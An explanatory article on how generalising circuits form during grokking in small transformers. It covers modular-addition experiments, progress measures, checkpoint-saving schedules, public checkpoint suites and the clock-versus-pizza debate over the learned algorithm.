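# How circuits that generalise form during the training of small transformers, and how to track them across checkpoints

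## Circuits, generalisation and grokking

A neural network computes its output from its input through many additions and multiplications with adjustable constants, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the outputs match a set of examples. Two networks can match the examples equally well even though one has stored every answer separately and the other follows a rule that also works on other examples. Small transformers, miniature versions of the networks behind language models, sometimes memorise their training examples early and begin to give right answers on unseen ones much later, after a long stretch with no visible improvement. Researchers call this late improvement grokking, after a word for thorough understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein.

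Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its weights and internal activity. It explains networks in terms of circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A generalising circuit applies a rule that also works on unseen examples, whereas a memorising circuit stores the training examples and gives right answers only on those. To find out how a circuit formed, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and take the same measurements on each.

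### One input through a small transformer

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The input is three tokens, the units of text a transformer processes: the first number, the second number and an equals sign. For example, if the input is 50, 70 and "=", the correct output is 7.

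The model first replaces each token with its column of 128 numbers from the embedding matrix, then adds a second vector of 128 numbers that depends only on the token's position. This gives three vectors, one per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any point the stream is the original embedding plus the sum of all outputs so far. A researcher can therefore subtract one contribution and see what difference it makes.

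Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at the equals sign by one weight matrix to get a query, a list of 32 numbers, and multiplies the vector at each position by a second matrix to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key is that position's score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights that are positive and sum to one. A third matrix produces a value at each position. The head averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix to bring it back to 128 numbers, and adds the result to the stream at the equals sign. If the attention weights on 50, 70 and "=" were 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the head would add 0.6 times what it extracts from 50 and 0.4 times what it extracts from 70. The network has four such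 heads, which work independently and in parallel. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, while the values and the output matrix determine what information it moves, and that the two can be studied separately.

The next component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has 512 neurons in this network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers now in the stream, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if not. Another matrix turns the 512 outputs back into 128 numbers, which are added to the stream. Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the equals sign into 113 numbers called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's prediction is the answer with the largest logit, so it is right if that answer is 7.

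A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly over 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, and putting 0.99 on the right answer gives about 0.01. Training loss is the average over the training examples, and test loss is the average over examples kept out of training. Accuracy is coarser because it only counts how often the right answer has the largest logit.

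In a two-layer transformer, the residual stream passes through a second set of heads and neurons before the unembedding, so the second-layer heads can use what the first-layer heads added. Some circuits need this. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text, only in models with at least two attention layers.

At each training update, the optimiser moves every weight a small distance in the direction that would lower the training loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight a little. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues (a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1), this shrinkage is 0.1 per cent per update, so decay alone would halve a weight in about 700 updates.

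Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output to see how the model's performance changes. For example, Nanda and colleagues set the residual stream's direct path around the MLP to zero, and in a separate test to its average value. Accuracy did not change in either test. The loss rose from 0.00000024 to about four times that with zeros and three times with the average, a large relative increase but a trivial absolute one. Researchers reporting an ablation therefore need to say what replaced the missing part and whether the damage is in accuracy or loss.

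### A table with gaps

The difference between storing answers and applying a rule is easiest to see in a small example. The table below shows addition modulo 5, with twenty entries given as training examples and five left blank as the test.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 |
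| **4** | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 |

A lookup table with twenty rows and the rule "add, and subtract 5 if the sum reaches 5" both reproduce every given entry, but only the rule fills the blanks. A network that had learned only that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter could fill the blanks at 0 + 3 and 3 + 1, because 3 + 0 and 1 + 3 are in the table, but not the other three. Test accuracy between chance and 100% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network has partly learned the full rule.

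The task is harder for the network than it looks to a reader, because the symbols arrive as unrelated tokens and nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes after 2. Storing the training sums, however, requires little of the network's capacity. The one-layer network above has roughly 225,000 weights, and its training set, 30 per cent of all pairs, contains about 3,800 sums.

### The discovery of grokking

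Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI presented the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2021), a paper at an ICLR workshop. In a longer version with the same title (2022), they trained small transformers to fill in tables like the one above for about a dozen operations. Most were arithmetic modulo 97: addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials. Others combined permutations of five objects. The transformers had two layers, a width of 128 and four heads per layer, with about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings.

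In the best-known run, the network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 updates, but test accuracy barely rose until about 100,000 updates and approached 100% only near 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about update 100 to about update 100,000, then fell. Anyone who had stopped training when test loss began to rise, as is common practice, would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

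The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues found that when they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table for the product of permutations, removing another 1 per cent of the table from the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together. For one of the polynomials, x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise within the allotted updates even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. The set-up is still a standard one. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses it for six operations modulo 97, of which four grokked and two never exceeded 78 per cent test accuracy.

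The delay also occurs outside arithmetic tasks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and even in linear regression. Linear regression has no heads or neurons, so a late rise in test accuracy alone does not show that a circuit has formed, and establishing that requires examining the model's internals.

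### Why the curves cannot date the rule

The generalising circuit may form gradually, starting well before test accuracy jumps. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the circuit can grow for many updates before it outweighs the memorising components and changes a prediction. Suppose that on some unseen pair the memorising components add 6 to the logit of a wrong answer, while the generalising circuit adds to the right answer's logit an amount that grows by 0.001 with every update. The prediction stays wrong for 6,000 updates and then flips. If the misleading contributions are of similar size on most unseen pairs, most predictions flip at about the same time, and accuracy rises sharply.

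Papers on grokking usually plot training time on a logarithmic axis, which makes the transition look even more sudden. In the division run, validation accuracy rose from near zero to near perfect between 100,000 and 1,000,000 updates. That interval covers most of the training but only one power of ten on the axis.

Test loss is more sensitive than accuracy, and in the invented example it would fall steadily. In real networks, it can also fail to reveal progress. Nanda and colleagues report that training and test loss both stayed flat for about 8,000 updates while other measurements showed the generalising circuit forming.

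Recent experiments also show that a network can keep learning while its training loss is nearly flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31 and chose in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. In all twenty runs, every training pair stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent over this window, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90 per cent. They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons at successive points, using only the training pairs. The new layer reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the hidden neurons already supported the right answers while the network was still giving wrong ones. Unusually, their optimiser takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient, which keeps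 the weights moving where an ordinary optimiser might slow down. The experiments therefore don't show how often learning continues behind a flat loss under standard training.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, in which transformers must chain two facts through a shared middle term. It treats the appearance of that middle term in the intermediate layers as the sign of the generalising circuit. The circuit was present early in training, and according to the paper, the grokking phase gradually increased the number of facts it could operate on.

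### Hidden progress

Two different histories could produce the same curves. In one, the optimiser drifts among weight settings that all fit the training data until it happens to find a general solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute a suggestion of this kind, a random walk, to Beren Millidge. In the other, the general solution builds up steadily before the curves show it.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) examined whether networks learn by blind search or gradual progress, using a problem that seems to require blind search. The input is a string of n bits, of which k are relevant. The label is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, and the network has to discover which bits are relevant. With 50 bits and 3 relevant ones, there are 19,600 candidate triples. A triple with even one wrong position predicts the label no better than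 chance, so testing triples one by one gives no hint of being close. Barak and colleagues showed that the optimiser makes gradual progress, even though the loss stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly, as it would in a blind search. The gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from the start, and training amplifies the difference with each update until it is large enough to affect the predictions.

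The main parity experiments drew fresh data at every step, so there was nothing to memorise, and grokking proper appeared only in runs with small training sets. The parity results therefore do not establish what happens in a network that has already memorised its data. They do prove that a plateau followed by a drop is compatible with steady progress, and they suggest looking for a way to measure that progress.

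Such a quantity is a progress measure. Nanda and colleagues adopted the concept from this work and use the term for a number, computed at each checkpoint, that changes gradually before a sudden change in behaviour and is causally linked to that change. The causal condition excludes numbers such as the count of training updates, which rises smoothly before every case of grokking but doesn't measure progress towards it. To show a causal link, a researcher has to know which components produce the behaviour and what happens without them. Researchers know this for modular addition, where the finished network turns the numbers into rotations of a circle and adds the angles.

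A progress measure can show when the generalising circuit forms, and in particular whether it is complete before test accuracy rises or only at that moment. Early findings do not quite agree on what the circuit needs in order to form. Power and colleagues produced their division curves without any weight decay, though they found that adding it more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. The hardest thing to explain is why the generalising circuit displaces memorisation at all, because by the time it takes over, the network already answers every training example correctly and changing its method can barely reduce the training loss.

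## Setting up training runs and saving checkpoints

To find out when the generalising circuit forms, a researcher needs a training run that groks reliably and enough checkpoints to see each change. Nanda and colleagues published both for a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Their settings are easy to copy, and other researchers have since retrained the network and reanalysed its checkpoints.

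### Task and model

The task should have a known rule and few enough inputs to list in full. Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs. The network's 113 logits on every pair form a table of about 1.44 million numbers, which fits in less than 6 megabytes and describes its complete behaviour. A researcher can recompute this table at every checkpoint, so the test loss is exact and any difference between two checkpoints comes from the weights. Five-digit addition, which Nanda and colleagues also tried, has ten billion pairs, so its test loss is always estimated from a sample. When they trained on new random sums at every update, training and test loss fell together. Grokking appeared only when they limited the training set to 700 sums.

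The model should be the smallest that learns the task, because the researcher will have to explain every part of the model. One layer is enough for modular addition. Two-layer networks also learn it, but Nanda and colleagues found that the training curves for these networks often contained slingshots, which are sudden spikes in the loss. Five two-layer runs ended with test losses between 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.065, whereas the one-layer runs ended near 2 × 10⁻⁷. Nanda and colleagues also left out layer normalisation, which most transformers use to rescale the residual stream before each component. Without it, the path from the neurons to the logits is a single matrix product, which is much easier to analyse.

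The number of weights follows from the sizes of the matrices:

| Part | Size | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding (113 numbers and "=") | 128 × 114 | 14,592 |
| Position embedding | 128 × 3 | 384 |
| Query, key, value and output matrices of four heads | 16 × (32 × 128) | 65,536 |
| Weights and constants into the neurons | 512 × 128 + 512 | 66,048 |
| Weights and constants out of the neurons | 128 × 512 + 128 | 65,664 |
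| Unembedding | 113 × 128 | 14,464 |
| **Total** | | **226,688** |

At four bytes per number, one checkpoint takes about 0.9 megabytes and 500 take about 453 megabytes. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, report that the public archive of the original run is 456 megabytes. It holds 500 checkpoints, one every 100 epochs from 0 to 49,900. They reloaded the checkpoint from epoch 40,000 and confirmed that it solves all 12,769 pairs with a mean loss of 0.00000024. Anyone who loads the archive can repeat this check before measuring anything else.

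### Data share, weight decay and optimiser

The share of data and the weight decay largely determine which curves appear. The main run's training share of 30 per cent left 8,939 pairs for the test. Other one-layer runs by Nanda and colleagues show how narrow the range for grokking is:

| Modulus | Share of pairs | Training pairs (approx.) | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10–20% | 1,300–2,600 | 1 | memorises; no generalisation in 40,000 epochs |
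| 113 | 30–50% | 3,800–6,400 | 1 | groks |
| 113 | 60–90% | 7,700–11,500 | 1 | generalises without a delay |
| 113 | 30% | 3,800 | 0 | memorises only |
| 53 | 30% | 840 | 1 | memorises only |
| 53 | 30% | 840 | 5 | groks |
| 401 | 5–10% | 8,000–16,000 | 1 | memorises only |
| 401 | 20% | 32,000 | 1 | generalises without a delay |
| 401 | 30% | 48,000 | 0.3–8 | generalises without a delay |

Neither the share nor the number of training pairs carries over from one modulus to another. The network never generalised with 16,000 pairs modulo 401, although a quarter as many were enough modulo 113. No runs modulo 401 used shares between 10 and 20 per cent, where grokking may well occur. A researcher who changes the modulus should therefore try a range of shares again before concluding that the new task doesn't grok.

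When Nanda and colleagues trained a model without weight decay, the test loss stayed high and they found no sign of the generalising circuit forming. Weight decay matters because it favours whichever solution works with smaller weights, and stronger weight decay makes the transition happen earlier. They write in their appendix that less weight decay slows grokking, but the times they list there show the opposite, with about 3,000 epochs for a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 for 1 and 20,000 for 3. They probably swapped the first and last figures.

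Dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons at each update, can replace weight decay. Networks with dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5 grokked on all three seeds. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never produced grokking. However, Nanda and colleagues added this penalty to the loss, whereas their weight decay acts on the weights directly, so the comparison changes both the type of penalty and how it is applied.

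The optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of each step. It applies weight decay as a separate shrinkage proportional to the learning rate, so an experiment that varies only the learning rate also varies how much the weights shrink per update. Nanda and colleagues computed each gradient on the full training set, so one epoch is one update and the order of the data doesn't matter. They trained for 40,000 epochs in their main experiments.

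### Seeds and numerical precision

A random seed fixes the initial weights and the choice of training pairs. Using a separate seed for each lets a study vary one while keeping the other fixed. Nanda and colleagues ran five seeds with the main settings. All five had memorised the training data by about epoch 1,400, but they generalised at different times, so the epoch at which one run generalises describes only that run. Fuentes and colleagues trained six more networks with the same settings. At epoch 40,000, these solved between 99.47 and 100 per cent of all pairs, so a study that needs a finished circuit should check each seed for remaining errors.

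Numerical precision matters because the loss becomes very small. 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, and the final mean loss is only about four times that gap, so small losses and gradients can round to zero. Nanda and colleagues produced slingshots in a one-layer network just by computing the loss at lower precision. They suspect that the adaptive optimiser reacts badly when some gradients vanish and others don't. Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax removes most of the rounding and takes very little extra compute in a network this small.

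### When to save, and what

Saving checkpoints at even intervals is simple but wastes storage. In the public archive, the training loss first falls below 0.001 at epoch 476, and the test loss stops falling at epoch 9,830, according to Fuentes and colleagues. Only five of the 500 checkpoints come before epoch 476, which is very few for studying memorisation, while 401 come after epoch 9,830, when the network has nearly finished changing.

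Logarithmic spacing has the opposite weakness of saving too few checkpoints late in the run. Saving at updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives only 16 checkpoints over the same run, with none between 8,192 and 16,384. Test accuracy passes 50 per cent inside that gap, near epoch 9,400. Logarithmic spacing suits the first few hundred updates, when the weights change quickly, but is a poor choice for a late transition.

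A mixed schedule works better. Saving every 10 epochs up to epoch 1,000, every 100 up to 15,000 and every 1,000 after that gives 266 checkpoints over 40,000 epochs. They take up about 240 megabytes, and 48 of them fall before epoch 476.

Adaptive spacing sets the interval between checkpoints during training, for example by saving whenever the test loss has changed by 5 per cent since the last checkpoint. The circuit can grow while the loss is flat, so the rule also needs a maximum interval. It is safer to train once with sparse checkpoints, find the part of training in which the circuit appears, and then retrain through that part with dense checkpoints.

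To resume training from the middle of a run, a researcher needs AdamW's two running averages as well as the weights. Saving the averages triples the size of a checkpoint to about 2.7 megabytes. The public archive is too small to contain them, so an exact continuation is possible only from epoch 0, when both averages are still zero. If each update uses only a batch of the data, the researcher also has to save the order of the batches, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator. Experiments that change one setting midway and compare the result with the original run require the same information. For measurement alone, the weights and the list of training pairs are enough. The list is needed to separate training loss from test loss.

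The analysis code belongs with the checkpoints. Fuentes and colleagues had to reconstruct the scripts for two of their analyses because they had not kept the originals. Outside contributors supplied two of their six retrained networks without checkpoints, so the team could not verify those files.

### Public checkpoints of language models

Training a language model takes far more computation than training a network on modular addition, so many researchers use checkpoints that others have published. The Pythia suite, from the AI research organisation EleutherAI, contains ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a collection of mostly English text. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) lists 154 checkpoints per model, saved at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes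 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

That interval is too long for some circuits. Induction heads form in Pythia models at some point after step 1,000, and Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found the public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 too far apart to follow the change. To measure how training examples influence one another, they trained a Pythia-14M model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. In that range, their run has 91 checkpoints and the public release has ten. They used different hardware and a different ordering of the Pile, so their run shows how induction heads can form in such a model, but not what happened between the original run's checkpoints.

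Other checkpoint suites begin later in training, as Xu (2026) found in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, which compares Pythia 1B with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

| Model or suite | Sizes and seeds | Length of training | First checkpoint after step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
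| Pythia | 14M to 12B, one original seed each | 300 billion tokens | 2 million tokens |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, ten seeds each including the original | 300 billion tokens | 2 million tokens |
| OLMo 1B | one run | 3,048 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | one run | 5,117 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |

The first OLMoE checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens, 0.4 per cent of the way through training. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work that places the formation of induction heads at about 2.5 billion tokens and that of several other circuits in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion. Xu reports induction heads in OLMoE at the first checkpoint, but they could have formed much earlier, and the published checkpoints can't show whether they appeared suddenly or gradually. OLMo 1B has no published checkpoints from within the first 2 billion tokens, so the checkpoints can't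 reveal a circuit that forms and disappears in that period.

Calculating token counts is safer than copying them. Step 8 of Pythia corresponds to about 16.8 million tokens and step 64 to about 134 million, but Xu's list gives half those numbers.

The PolyPythias add nine new seeds at each of five sizes, for a total of about 7,000 new checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues also released the tokenised data in the order each run used. This matters because the training code shuffles whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so two seeds see different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order. Two of the 410M runs had loss spikes and ended as outliers, so the loss curve is worth checking before choosing a seed.

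An older multi-seed suite from Stanford has five seeds for each of two sizes of GPT-2, with 600 checkpoints per run. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) leaves out one GPT-2 Medium seed because of a known fault, and the same seed of GPT-2 Small to keep the sizes comparable.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses larger models: OLMo-2 at three sizes up to 13 billion parameters, OLMo-3 at 7 billion, and Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project. It samples about 20 checkpoints per model over at most the first trillion tokens. With checkpoints this far apart, the early circuits may form entirely between the first two. For small models, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) comes with checkpoints from new controlled runs labelled 31M.

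A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a finished model trained on the same amount of data. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens in total. The checkpoints did consistently worse on language and mathematics tasks because each finished model had completed its learning-rate schedule. Checkpoints from two suites can therefore differ at the same token count just because one run was planned to be longer.

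### Loading checkpoints and reading activations

Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, stores each checkpoint as a revision, a named version of the same model. A researcher can load Pythia's checkpoint from step 3,000 by passing the name "step3000" to the site's transformers library. OLMo-2 names include both the step and the token count. Each Pythia 1B checkpoint takes about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and the whole series takes around 300 gigabytes, so most studies download a selection. *Learning to Read Out* uses 32 checkpoints, including all 20 that Pythia offers before step 10,000. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) covers all 154 checkpoints of the 14M model.

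Researchers use hooks to read activations, which are the numbers that a model's components produce on a given input. A hook is a function that PyTorch, the usual software for training networks, runs each time a chosen component produces its output. It can record the output or replace it, so researchers can use the same code for measurement and ablation. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, provides a named hook for each head's queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the residual stream at every layer. It also offers small language models of one to four layers with about 200 checkpoints each, spaced roughly exponentially. Its standard loader rewrites some weights by default, for example by merging normalisation constants into neighbouring matrices. This preserves the model's predictions but changes the sizes of its weights, so anyone tracking weight norms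 across checkpoints should switch it off.

Analyses of early checkpoints can also fail at low precision. Xu had to run Pythia 1B at 32-bit precision because some attention values near the start of training were too small for the 16-bit format. Xu's method divides a head's attention to a target position by its attention elsewhere, so the result is undefined when the attention elsewhere rounds to zero.

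## Working out the finished circuit for modular addition

Researchers usually start analysing a circuit at the last checkpoint, when the circuit is complete and weight decay has removed most of the memorising components around it. At earlier checkpoints the two are mixed, and a researcher who doesn't yet know what the circuit will look like can't separate them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that learned to combine permutations of five objects. At update 130,000, one neuron's response to its left-hand input was almost constant within each of six sets of permutations. At update 100,000, the neuron already responded strongly to one of the sets, but its responses within the other sets varied too much for anyone to recognise the pattern.

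If we start from the finished circuit, we may miss anything the network used for a while and then dropped, because it may leave no trace in the final weights.

### Adding angles on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that their finished network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much as a clock adds hours. They call the method Fourier multiplication. It uses a few frequencies, each a whole number k from 1 to 56. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number moves it k full turns around the circle, back to the same point. So 120 and 7 have the same angle, and the network needs no separate step to subtract 113.

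For each frequency, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, this is only a weighted sum.

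The network then adds the results for all its frequencies to get the logit for c. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, which makes w = 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The embedding gives cos(3w) = −0.901, sin(3w) = 0.434, cos(5w) = −0.223 and sin(5w) = −0.975. Step 2 gives cos(8w) = 0.623 and sin(8w) = 0.782, which are the coordinates of the number 1 on the circle. Step 3 gives seven logits:

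| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logit** | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |

The largest logit belongs to 1, which is correct. The paper misprints the first identity where it introduces the algorithm, with cos(wa)cos(wa) in place of cos(wa)cos(wb), but gives the correct form later. In this example the misprinted version gives 1.23, which is impossible for a cosine.

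### Why the network needs several frequencies

In the example, the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.377 below the right answer. Modulo 113, the points on the circle are much closer together. With k = 1, the numbers on either side of the right answer score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, which is only about 0.0015 below it.

This gap is the same at every frequency because 113 is prime, so each frequency arranges the same 113 points in a different order. The frequency determines which wrong answers score closest to the right answer. For k = 14 they are the numbers 8 above and 8 below it, and for k = 35 the numbers 42 above and below. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency therefore tends to score badly at another, and adding the cosines widens the gap. When the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues' network uses are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers,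 16 away, score about 2.59.

To reach the final loss of 0.00000024, a network using one frequency would have to multiply the cosine by about 10,000, while a network using these five would have to multiply each cosine by only about 7. Large logits require large weights, which weight decay penalises.

### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in four ways. First, they looked for periodic structure by taking a Fourier transform of the embedding, which measures how strongly it varies at each of the 56 frequencies. The embedding varied appreciably at only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of these, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An even spread over all 56 would have ruled out the account, but the sparsity supports it less strongly, because other methods of addition also start from sines and cosines.

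The next test concerns the output map, the matrix product that turns the 512 neuron outputs into 113 logits. This matrix could depend on up to 113 independent directions in the neuron outputs, but if the network uses the proposed algorithm, it needs only ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. A rank-10 approximation of this form left a residual of less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm.

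Each of the ten directions should also carry the cosine or sine of w(a + b) at its frequency. For the cosine at k = 14, Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the measured ones have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes. If both had been positive, the direction would have carried cos(w(a − b)), and the network would have been computing a difference. Across the ten directions, the predicted cosine or sine explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance. A sum of five cosines with fitted weights explained 95 per cent of the variance across all 1.44 million logits.

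The third kind of evidence came from individual neurons. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's output with a degree-two polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency. This explained more than 85 per cent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, but fitted the other 79 less well. The 44 neurons assigned to k = 14 also had output weights containing only that frequency. Neurons that mixed frequencies freely would have contradicted the claim that the network runs a separate calculation for each frequency.

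These three tests show that the structure is present, but not that the network depends on it. For that, Nanda and colleagues used ablations:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron outputs | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
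| Remove the ten directions from the neuron outputs | 5.27 |

Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. This suggests that the network uses the key frequencies to compute its answers, rather than producing them as a by-product of some other method, and that the account leaves out no other frequency the network needs. The loss of 5.27 is the most telling figure, since it is worse than guessing evenly among all 113 answers. The loss was already tiny before the improvements in the middle rows, so they mainly show that nothing important was lost.

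The evidence is strongest at the two ends of the network, where the embedding supplies sines and cosines and the output map receives the cosine and sine of the sum. It is less certain how the network computes the products in between, and later researchers have disagreed about this step.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention weights fixed so that every position counted equally. They argue that the first uses the clock, their name for the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, and that the second uses a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

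The clock has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. Ordinary attention can do this because the attention weights depend on the input and multiply the values. With fixed weights, attention can only add or average the two embeddings.

The pizza algorithm works from the average. The midpoint between a and b on the circle is cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point at angle w(a + b)/2. It therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, though it can fall on either side of the centre. To remove that ambiguity, the network takes absolute values, which it can build from pairs of neurons because |x| is the sum of what a neuron outputs for x and for −x. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t, so applying it to half the summed angle gives roughly the cosine of the full angle. The trained network used a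 more complicated combination of the same kind. The resulting logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The pizza algorithm's logit is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 both give 1. In the clock algorithm, the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest by 0.377 for both sums. In the pizza algorithm, the margin is still 0.377 for 4 + 4 but only 0.084 for 2 + 6, because 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre.

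Zhong and colleagues could therefore distinguish the two algorithms by their logits. They kept only one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network's embedding and compared the logits with each algorithm's formula. For all three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. They also measured how a small change to either input's embedding affects a logit. In the pizza algorithm, changing a's embedding has the same effect as changing b's, because only the sum of the embeddings matters, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b. The average similarity between the effects of changing a's and b's embeddings was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one.

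Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp transition between the two types. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they behaved like the clock. An explanation of one network may therefore not hold for another that differs only in width.

Some networks were neither, and arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve instead of a circle. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues passed their test for circular embeddings, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The test was strict and many of these networks had unusual attention, so the figure doesn't measure how often standard networks depart from a circle.

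Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division between clock and pizza networks. They downloaded one of each that Zhong and colleagues published and examined the neurons for one frequency in each network, using the totals those neurons receive before negative values are set to zero. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the input pairs filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do, whereas a true clock would have put them on the circumference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

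They also cite a finding that first-layer neurons fit sums such as cos(wa) + cos(wb) better than the products that Nanda and colleagues describe. The two findings differ partly because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, while the newer work fits their inputs. The neurons set negative inputs to zero, which turns the sum into a function that contains products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), so both fits can be good in the same network. The remaining disagreement is over whether the attention heads or the neurons do most of the multiplying. Nanda and colleagues report that two of their four heads produce products themselves, so settling the question for their network would require measuring how much the heads and the neurons each contribute.

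### Circuits for combining permutations

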